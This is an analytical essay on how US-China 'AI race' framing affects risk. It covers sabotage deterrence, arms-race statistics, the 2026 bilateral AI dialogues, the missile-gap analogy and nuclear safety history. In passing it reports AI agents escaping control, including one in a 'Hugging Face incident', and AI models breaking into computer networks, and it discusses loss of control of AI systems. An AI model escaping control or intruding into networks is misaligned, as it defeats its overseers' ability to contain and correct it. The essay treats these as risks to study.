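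The two effects can also combine. Suppose each government in the example above starts with 78% trust, and that controls lower it by 8 percentage points and race language lowers it by 6. Either alone would leave trust above the two-thirds threshold, at 70% or 72%, but together they lower it to 64% and the race begins. Dropping either the controls or the language would then prevent the race.

Race framing may also have helped to produce the controls, since officials who think second place is a disaster have more reason to slow a rival. If so, an analyst who counts only the effect of speeches would underestimate the framing's influence. But the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the rivalry with China would probably have led to some chip controls without any talk of an AI race. Officials who want to keep the controls could still describe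 them as limited, for example as a ban on military use, which would alarm Beijing less than a promise to stay as far ahead as possible.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead may try to stop it by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this threat could keep the peace, because rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate the world through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state would first spy on a rival's project, then damage its training runs through cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. They think that if every government knew this, none would make a reckless bid for superintelligence. To make the threat more stable, they recommend that states explain in advance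 how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons works. Everyone notices a nuclear attack, and neither superpower can prevent the other from retaliating. But a government might not notice a secret training run, and two governments might disagree about how much progress justifies sabotage. Developers can also keep copies of a model and restart the work elsewhere. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticized the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, described changes the proposal would need before it could deter anyone.

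Defending data centres creates a further problem. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists ways to avert an attack on an AI project, including protecting or concealing the site, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the potential attacker. Concealment makes an attack less likely to succeed but makes the project look more sinister. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, which may be impossible after a cyberattack or an assassination. Reassurance works best with openness, which concealment prevents. Good protection would also remove the vulnerability that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on.

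A short calculation shows why sabotage is likelier than bombing. Let q be the chance, in a government's eyes, that a rival's project will give it a decisive lead. Suppose an attack stops the project half the time but starts a war with probability w, and that this war would be as bad as losing the race. The attack removes an expected loss of q/2 and adds one of w, so it pays if

q > 2w.

If bombing a data centre carries a 10% risk of war and a covert cyberattack carries a 1% risk, bombing is worthwhile when q is above 20% and the cyberattack when q is above 2%. A race frame that raised q from 10% to 30% would make bombing seem worthwhile, but the cyberattack would already have seemed worthwhile at 10%. These thresholds depend heavily on how bad the war would be. If war were five times as bad as losing the race, bombing would never be worthwhile, and the cyberattack would be worthwhile only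 when q was above 10%.

Rendall and colleagues have similar doubts about preventive war. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it's hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues still see a danger if one side's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself, since the United States was once willing to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to end in war.

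Their point about science fiction implies that warning officials about AI can make an attack more likely, because a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence won't go to war to prevent it. Race framing and warnings of a shared danger both weaken that disbelief. A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to sabotage a careless rival even if it doesn't want to win the race. Warnings of a shared danger also give the rival a reason to accept inspection, which race framing doesn't, but neither removes the temptation to attack.

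### Earlier arms races and war

Statistical research on arms races offers some guidance, although it concerns armies and navies. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 (82%) became wars, compared with three of the other 71 (4%).

Much of Wallace's result came from the way he counted. He treated each pair of countries in the world wars as a separate case, so two wars supplied many of his examples. Paul Diehl's 1983 reanalysis merged such cases and measured military build-ups differently. Of 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up, three became wars (25%), compared with 10 of the other 74 (14%). With so few cases, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Susan Sample later found that build-ups were associated with escalation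 between major powers before the Second World War, but that the link weakened afterward, when nuclear weapons made war far more destructive.

None of this establishes that arms races cause wars. Governments arm when they expect to fight, so the same quarrel can produce both the weapons and the war. Studies that look only at disputes also miss any dispute that an arms race prevented by deterring one side. The studies measure military spending, but private companies pay for most of the American AI build-up, and no data set records how politicians describe that build-up. The research gives officials a reason to worry about build-ups between rivals, but it doesn't give them a percentage they can apply to AI, let alone to race language.

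### Kreps's case for moving faster

If uncertainty drives the security dilemma, reducing that uncertainty should ease the dilemma. In the opening chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps uses this argument to defend moving more quickly through the uncertain period before AGI, which she compares to the early nuclear age. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's limits and went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

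Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Most crises escalate because governments misread each other, and a good AGI system could forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or what sanctions would lead to. If American and Chinese systems gave similar forecasts, the two governments would have a common starting point for diplomacy. Governments and companies could agree on how to test their own systems and report the results without sharing the technology.

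Her case depends on two assumptions. The first is that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long dangerous period to shorten. Miles Brundage, in the next chapter, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the period can't be shortened by much.

The second assumption is that rivals can follow each other's progress through published tests, the size of training runs or data centres' electricity use. Race framing makes this harder if it encourages secrecy. Kreps describes openness as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its work loses out to one that doesn't, and she accepts that secret, unreliable "almost-AGIs" would make misunderstandings worse.

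To reduce the total risk, speed also has to shorten the dangerous period by more than it raises the danger in each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a disastrous US-China crisis is 2% a year. The chance of at least one crisis over 20 years is then 33%, and shortening the period to five years would cut it to 10%. But if the haste and secrecy of a race raised the yearly chance to 8%, the five-year chance would be 34%, about the same as over 20 years at the slower pace. Kreps's argument supports fast development in plain view, but not the kind of race that Trump and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission have called for.

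### The agreements of 2026

The United States and China talked about AI safety throughout 2026 while competing over the same technology. When Trump visited Beijing in May, Bessent said the two sides were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, mainly to keep them from criminals and terrorists. He said Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The summit ended without a signed text on AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes other tensions, including new American sanctions on Chinese firms and a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of stealing AI on an "industrial scale".

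The talks became more concrete in September. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on the 20th, and the two sides left chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026)). He wanted the system to cover attacks by groups outside government and AI agents that escape control, as OpenAI's had in the Hugging Face incident (Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

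Xi then visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed to formally establish the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version of the agreement still uses "AI", as the side-by-side texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Neither version limits what a developer may build.

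Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had said that whoever won AI would win. The strongest form of the critics' claim, that race talk makes cooperation impossible, is therefore false. But the frame did influence how far Trump was willing to go. At the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Kreps said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI in global competition makes it very difficult to take "aggressive action together".

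At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They remained far apart in public. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump rejected global rules and warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)). China would prefer to write such rules through the United Nations. Its foreign ministry had called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI when a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

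The clearest result from Shenzhen was a promise about military operations. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major operation should start without human involvement, and that competition over AI would not affect this promise. In the same interview, carried by AsiaOne, he said American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If both armed forces kept the promise, it would reduce the risk of automated escalation. But nobody outside a command centre can see whether a person made the decision or just approved a computer's recommendation. A week after the summit, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

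The dialogue had produced few visible results by late November. Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would be serious enough to report or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as due that month. It is not clear whether officials held a separate round or treated the leaders' meeting as the next exchange. Abiri wants them to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

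Both governments can accept these agreements without trusting each other much. A country that reports an accident honestly while its rival keeps quiet gives up far less than one that slows its research alone. Talks can also help a government compete. Former American officials who spoke to Chow for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) said that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The 2026 agreements are therefore good evidence that the two countries can cooperate when each gives up little, but weak evidence that either would slow down if the other did.

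If Bessent is right that China agreed to talk because the United States was ahead, then racing helped bring about cooperation, contrary to the critics' argument. But he had an obvious interest in saying so, and China had its own reasons to talk, including the danger from terrorists and runaway agents. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. An agreement on which offices will run the incident channel, and which kinds of accident they must report, would take little more trust than the two governments have already shown. They would need much more trust to agree to limit the pace of development, and would first need a way to check compliance.

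## Checking whether the frame creates the race it describes

Race framing could also raise the risk by becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), where he described it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, and depositors rush to withdraw their money. The bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, and the depositors can then cite the failure as proof that they were right.

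For race framing to have created an AI race in Merton's sense, three things must be true:

1. The belief in a race was false, or at least premature, when it spread.
2. People acted on it.
3. Their actions made it true.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at first. "Premature" covers a race that would have started later anyway but that the framing brought forward, which still matters if safety researchers needed the extra years. The third test is the easiest to misapply. An insolvent bank that fails after a rumour would have failed without it, so showing that a race followed the race talk isn't enough to show that the talk caused it.

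### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

The American fear of a "missile gap" shows how the tests work on a case with a known outcome. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch the Sputnik satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts could see little of Soviet territory, so they estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build. Politicians and journalists often treated these estimates as forecasts of how many it would build. John F. Kennedy attacked the government over the gap in 1958 and during his 1960 presidential campaign.

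| Date of American estimate | Estimated Soviet intercontinental missiles | Actual number ready to launch |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Up to 100 in 1960 | 4 at most |
| August 1958 | Up to 500 in 1961 or 1962 | About 4 in late 1961, a few dozen in late 1962 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 at that time | About 4 |

The belief was false. Soviet leaders had decided against building their first missile in large numbers because it was huge and easy to spot, and it took many hours to prepare. Photographs from American spy satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, gradually exposed the mistake.

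The belief in a missile gap helped to start American missile programmes that continued after it was disproved. President Eisenhower sped up several programmes after Sputnik, and in March 1961 Kennedy asked for more missile submarines and twice the capacity to make Minuteman missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, so the administration approved much of this force after it knew the truth. The Air Force and its supporters in Congress wanted even more missiles, and McNamara thought 1,000 Minutemen was about the smallest number he could defend.

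The Soviet Union had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles by 1972, so it did eventually build the huge arsenal that Americans had feared, a decade later than they expected. McNamara said in 1967 that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one, and historians generally agree. They see the American lead as one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. In 1963 Moscow also approved a light missile that it could mass-produce, as the Americans were doing with Minuteman.

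Historians give other causes for the Soviet build-up, including the humiliation of withdrawing from Cuba, the influence of the armed forces under Leonid Brezhnev and a wish to match the United States. Moscow had also created a separate missile force and begun work on a better missile before Kennedy took office. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that a simple spiral did not fit the record, because American spending on strategic weapons fell while the Soviet arsenal grew. The American build-up probably made the Soviet one faster and larger, but Moscow would very likely have built a big missile force anyway.

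### Whether the belief was true when it spread

Some researchers expected talk of an AI race to have similar effects. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. They warned that the rhetoric could discourage cooperation and careful debate even if nobody was racing yet. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which cites their paper, adds that people in a race come to see ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them.

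Some versions of the claim that China is racing to win AI are plainly true. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Chinese companies are openly trying to catch up with American ones. The disputed claim is that the Chinese state is trying to build superintelligence first so it can permanently dominate other countries. Katzke and Futerman make a similar distinction for the United States, which could seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

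Ó hÉigeartaigh has become the leading critic of the belief that China is racing to build superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

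He compares what Americans say about China with Chinese policy documents and visible government action. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. They find that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and they see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government's plans are mostly about spreading AI through the economy and making it less dependent on cheap exports.

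Transformer gives more detail, based on *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The country's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. If they are right, a country can't reach AGI just by building bigger data centres.

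These findings all come from works that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote, so they are not independent of one another. But other people have reached similar conclusions. Kyle Chan, who wrote Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, told Transformer that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical products. A Chinese expert quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* said there was some interest in AGI, but that it was not driving Communist Party policy or private investment.

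The lack of visible signs of a superintelligence project is evidence against one, since a large project would need scarce chips and well-known scientists. It isn't proof, because a government could hide the project and publish ordinary plans about factories. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% chance that China has such a project. Suppose also that outsiders would have a 40% chance of seeing no clear sign if the project exists, and a 95% chance if it doesn't. Seeing no clear sign then cuts the 30% to about 15%, which an official responsible for national security still could not ignore.

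The evidence of Chinese ambition is strongest for companies, and it has grown in 2026. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese developers are pursuing AI that improves itself, the technology most likely to turn a small lead into a large one. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. They also have less money than American companies. Transformer puts Zhipu's fundraising, including its stock market listing, at around $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI.

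The Chinese government also has ambitious plans for AI. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) counts 52 mentions of AI in the new Five-Year Plan, about five times as many as in the previous one, and the plan gives computing power its own chapter. China aims to integrate AI across 90% of its economy by 2030. VandeHei writes that both countries believe whichever has the most powerful AI will set global standards and lead economically and militarily for decades. But he concludes that China cares most about adoption and state control, while the United States cares most about building superior AI faster.

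Some analysts think China would pursue advanced AI without foreign encouragement. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) traces this ambition to the country's long habit of treating science as the main driver of development and state-building. That explains why China would want advanced AI whatever Americans said, but it doesn't show that Beijing wants to reach superintelligence before anyone else.

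The disputed belief therefore looks premature. In November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its Manhattan Project, the journalist Garrison Lovely examined the case for a Chinese race to AGI and found no substantive proof. The evidence about the Chinese state has changed less since then than the evidence about Chinese companies. China's leaders, unlike Khrushchev, have not boasted of a weapon they don't have, so Americans can't blame the mistake on Chinese bluffing.

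### Who spread the belief and what they gained

American alarm about Chinese AI began with China's 2017 plan, according to Transformer, and companies soon used it to their advantage. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a scandal over users' data and warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

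AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* described in 2023 how industry and national security figures were already using the race to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to win state support for large-scale AI. Transformer's 2026 investigation draws on testimony, advertisements, lobbying documents, donations and appointments, and shows how broad these requests became.

| Who used the race argument | What they wanted or gained |
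|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the armed forces | A bigger Pentagon AI budget. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI one worth $249 million |
| OpenAI | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. Its 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than 30 times |
| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | The defeat of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models |
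| Anthropic | Tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell its chips abroad, on the argument that America wins by sharing its technology |

Anthropic and Nvidia both cited the race with China but drew opposite conclusions about chip sales. Officials can learn little about which policy to choose from an argument that supports both. The disagreement also suggests that many people start with the policy they want and then cite China to justify it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that this is an open secret in Washington, where the word "China" can get anything done.

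A self-interested claim can still be true. Altman's need for money gave the official a reason to check his 2017 claim, but the claim failed because the official did not believe the project existed. Lobbyists amplified the belief in a race, but many security specialists held it sincerely. Some key figures behind President Biden's chip controls had no products to sell and came from research centres that the foundation Open Philanthropy paid to study catastrophic risks. (Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of academic and policy writing, traces the frame largely to officials and commentators who see AI as the key to national security and ideological competition.

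Both groups affected policy. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, recalls that American officials in 2021 and 2022 worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, and that this became a worry about China. By January 2025, Axios reporters quoted by Transformer were writing that every background conversation with Biden's top officials "came back to China". The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The chip controls followed the same logic. The belief passes the second test, at least in the United States, although some who acted on it were probably using it as an excuse.

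### How predictions of a security takeover can come true

The prophecy can also fulfil itself within one country. Anton Leicht wrote about this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025). In international relations, "securitisation" means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that ordinary rules and debate may be set aside. Leicht uses the word in a more practical sense, to mean that control over AI moves from companies and civilian officials to the national security apparatus. He criticised influential writers, including Aschenbrenner and the trio of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, for treating this shift as inevitable.

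Leicht saw little sign of it at the time. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in data centres for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. The Chinese Communist Party treated AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers. A takeover would also be expensive and would disrupt a commercial system that was already keeping America ahead.

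In his account, two groups could bring about the shift anyway. The first group gains from predicting it. Leading AI companies could use close government ties to shut out newcomers, defence contractors could win long contracts, and safety advocates could find a message that appeals to Republicans. The second group only wants to be ready, so when its members see important people predicting a security takeover, they rewrite their proposals in the language of security. Money, staff and draft laws then move in that direction until the prediction comes true. Leicht thinks the change would be hard to reverse, because the people who benefit from the secrecy, contracts and budgets would want to keep them.

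Some of what Leicht feared has since happened. Hegseth has ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with national security among its main tasks. But in 2026 AI models began breaking into real computer networks, which would have drawn security agencies' attention regardless of how people had talked about AI in 2025. Leicht acknowledged that AI might matter more to national security than he thought. His argument is strongest for the period before 2026, when security agencies had less to react to.

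If US security agencies took over AI development, that would also give China better evidence of a race than any speech could. Chinese planners can dismiss a Scale AI advertisement as marketing, but they would find it harder to dismiss a secret Pentagon programme.

### Whether China has started to race

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) explains how American language could change Chinese policy. American companies address their warnings to Washington, but China's leaders hear them too. If those leaders came to believe that whoever fell behind in AI would be permanently subjugated, they could do whatever it took to catch up. If they thought they couldn't, they could try to stop everyone's progress, for example by disrupting chip production in Taiwan. Arbel and Tokson add that each side's spending gives the other new evidence for its fears, so the competition can sustain itself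 once it has begun.

American rhetoric about AI competition with China hardened between June 2024, when Aschenbrenner published his call to beat China, and July 2025, when the White House published "Winning the Race". Several Chinese decisions from about that time look like steps towards racing, but each has other plausible causes.

| Change in China | Why it might be a response to race talk | What else could explain it |
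|---|---|---|
| A $47.5 billion chip fund, May 2024 | It reduces dependence on a hostile rival | It was the third such fund in ten years, and American chip controls had made the need urgent |
| A Bank of China plan to put 1 trillion yuan into the AI industry, January 2025 | It came as American politicians were calling for victory | China was already supporting industries it considered strategic |
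| Advice to AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, early 2025 | It treats their knowledge as a national secret | Officials also feared that the United States might arrest them |
| A chapter on computing power in the Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Computing power is what a race would need | So would a plan to put AI in 90% of the economy |
| Work on self-improving AI, 2026 | Companies don't want to be left behind for good | American companies had shown that AI could speed up AI research |

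China's chip funds allow a rough check on timing. China put about 139 billion yuan into the first in 2014, 204 billion into the second in 2019 and 344 billion into the third. The second was 47% larger than the first, and the third 69% larger than the second. Growth sped up after American policy hardened, but China had been spending heavily long before anyone in Washington spoke of a race to superintelligence. Chip controls are also a more obvious reason for the increase than speeches are.

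Domestic problems explain much of the rest. VandeHei notes that China's population has shrunk for four straight years and that 19% of its young people are unemployed. Robots and automation help with the shrinking population, and new industries might help with unemployment. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 also persuaded officials that Chinese companies could compete, and most of the enthusiasm that followed went into products. Governments outside the rivalry spent more too. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. This suggests that the technology's progress was enough to attract public money, although Europe is not a perfect comparison because the Commission's president also used race language.

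Beijing has also not copied American language. When Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" in September 2026, China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. It warned that such an AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China scholar Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, though the article did not call for slowing down and may not reflect a change in policy. The article shows that the idea of superintelligence has reached the top of the Party. Leaders who take the idea seriously could respond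 with caution or by rushing to build it.

The most direct evidence that race framing affects China is a remark by a Chinese participant at an AI conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks was there when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. The participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, and the participant may have wanted to embarrass the Americans. But it describes a plausible way for race framing to help create a race, because advocates of restraint lose arguments at home when a rival announces that it intends to win.

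American haste could also make the race closer even if it alarmed no one. Arbel and Tokson argue that a faster leader speeds up its competitors because AI knowledge leaks. One way this happens is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Commercial competition alone would cause this kind of leakage, so race framing is responsible only for any speed it adds.

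On the third test, the prophecy has only partly come true. Chinese companies are closer to racing for AGI than they were in 2024, and the state supports them more generously. But Transformer found no concerted government effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, as a national AGI project would require. Rendall and colleagues see none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, but they warn that China may yet feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. To check whether that is happening, officials could watch for a target date for AGI in a government plan, leading scientists who stop publishing, or chips moving from many companies to one state laboratory.

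### Whether high stakes would cause a race anyway

One objection is that the stakes would create a race even if nobody talked about one. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, any competent government would work that out for itself. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, a large enough prize makes both countries accelerate regardless of what each expects the other to do.

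If this is right, race framing can have only a limited effect. If China had a 90% chance of racing even without American race framing, the framing could add at most ten percentage points. If that chance were 30%, it could add up to 70. The objection is therefore stronger when the prize is obvious than when governments are still deciding whether it is real.

Governments still seem to be deciding whether to race for AGI. Some of Trump's advisers have rejected the idea that AGI is near, and Transformer quotes one of them, Sriram Krishnan, calling it "a distraction". Chinese advisers have had similar doubts. Governments act on what they believe the prize to be, and essays, speeches and lobbying can change that belief long before anyone can check it. In 1958 the Soviet Union had much clearer evidence of what missiles could do than governments now have about AGI, and it still chose to wait for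 a better missile.

The objection becomes stronger as AI improves. A government that watches AI systems break into well-defended networks can see that the technology has military value without hearing it from Andreessen or Altman. Chinese planners can also see American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, whatever American officials say. Race framing was probably most able to create a race from about 2022 to 2025, when the stakes were least certain. From now on it is more likely to affect when a race starts and how bitter it becomes.

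Timing could still matter a great deal. If American rhetoric led China to begin a crash programme in 2027 instead of 2030, researchers would have three fewer years to learn how to control the AI systems it might produce. The missile gap also suggests officials should correct false beliefs early. By the time McNamara knew the gap did not exist, the American missile programme already had factories, budgets and supporters in Congress.

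## Checking whether security establishments take loss of control seriously

Defenders of race framing expect it to give defence ministries and intelligence agencies more responsibility for AI, which they think would make a catastrophe less likely. These institutions routinely plan for unlikely disasters, and they have the money to study a danger for years and the authority to shut down a project. They also want weapons they can control, because a missile that picks its own target threatens the country that owns it. Officers who already guard against spies, mutinies and faulty warheads should readily recognise an AI system that escapes control as a threat.

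The argument works only if these officials worry about losing control of their own side's AI. They might instead worry about an enemy's AI, such as a Chinese system that breaks into American power stations, which is a reason to go faster. Or they might worry about misuse, such as terrorists using a model to design a virus, which is a reason to guard models and screen their users. Neither worry gives a government much reason to check whether its own systems do what it intends.

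Security analysts can easily overlook loss of control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a familiar formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. A threat normally means someone with hostile intentions and the ability to act on them. An analyst who looks only for enemies will therefore enter zero for threat when an American model runs on an American network, and the risk will be zero however weak the safeguards are. The Federation warns that poor oversight of a powerful AI system could lead to loss of control, and the system itself would then become the threat.

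### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The defenders' best historical example is the Manhattan Project. In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the project's weapons laboratory, met a small group of physicists in Berkeley to discuss how a bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Fusion would release more heat, which might cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the research. Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, soon worked out that ignition was extremely unlikely.

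The calculation compares how fast hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy as radiation. A nuclear fire can spread only if the gain is faster. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set this out in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first test. They chose assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, by a factor of at least 1.6. They recommended further work anyway, because the argument was complicated and rested on few experiments.

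Compton later said he would have stopped the Manhattan Project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. In the 2013 race model, that threshold corresponds to an enmity of only 0.000003, even though his rival was Nazi Germany. An official who would accept a ten per cent risk of losing control of AI would be tolerating a risk more than 30,000 times as large.

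It is unclear whether anyone applied this limit at the time. Compton's figure comes from an interview published in 1959, and Bethe denied that anyone had calculated a probability. Rivalry with Germany doesn't seem to have loosened the safety rule, but following it hardly delayed the work, because a few physicists could do the calculations while everyone else kept building. The physicists also had a theory of nuclear reactions to work from. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a new model will do, so they have to test it, and a race leaves less time for testing.

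Experts can also get such calculations wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about six million tons of TNT. The actual figure was 15 million. They had underestimated it because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute very little. The fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

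### Nuclear accidents and false alarms

American engineers learned to make nuclear weapons much safer. Their "always/never" rule is that a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never explode otherwise. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In 1968 the Pentagon required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in new weapons be below one in a million in any accident, and below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. Engineers also fitted many weapons with locks that prevent arming without a code. No nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

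The Pentagon set these strict limits on its own weapons in the middle of an arms race, which supports the defenders. But when safety conflicted with readiness for war, it often put readiness first. For much of the 1960s, the US Air Force kept armed bombers in the air day and night so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. It ended these flights only in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered plutonium. In *Command and Control* (2013), Eric Schlosser recounts that engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in 1974 that some older weapons were not safe enough. One of them was a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert. The Pentagon didn't remove it from those bombers until 1990, when the Cold War was ending.

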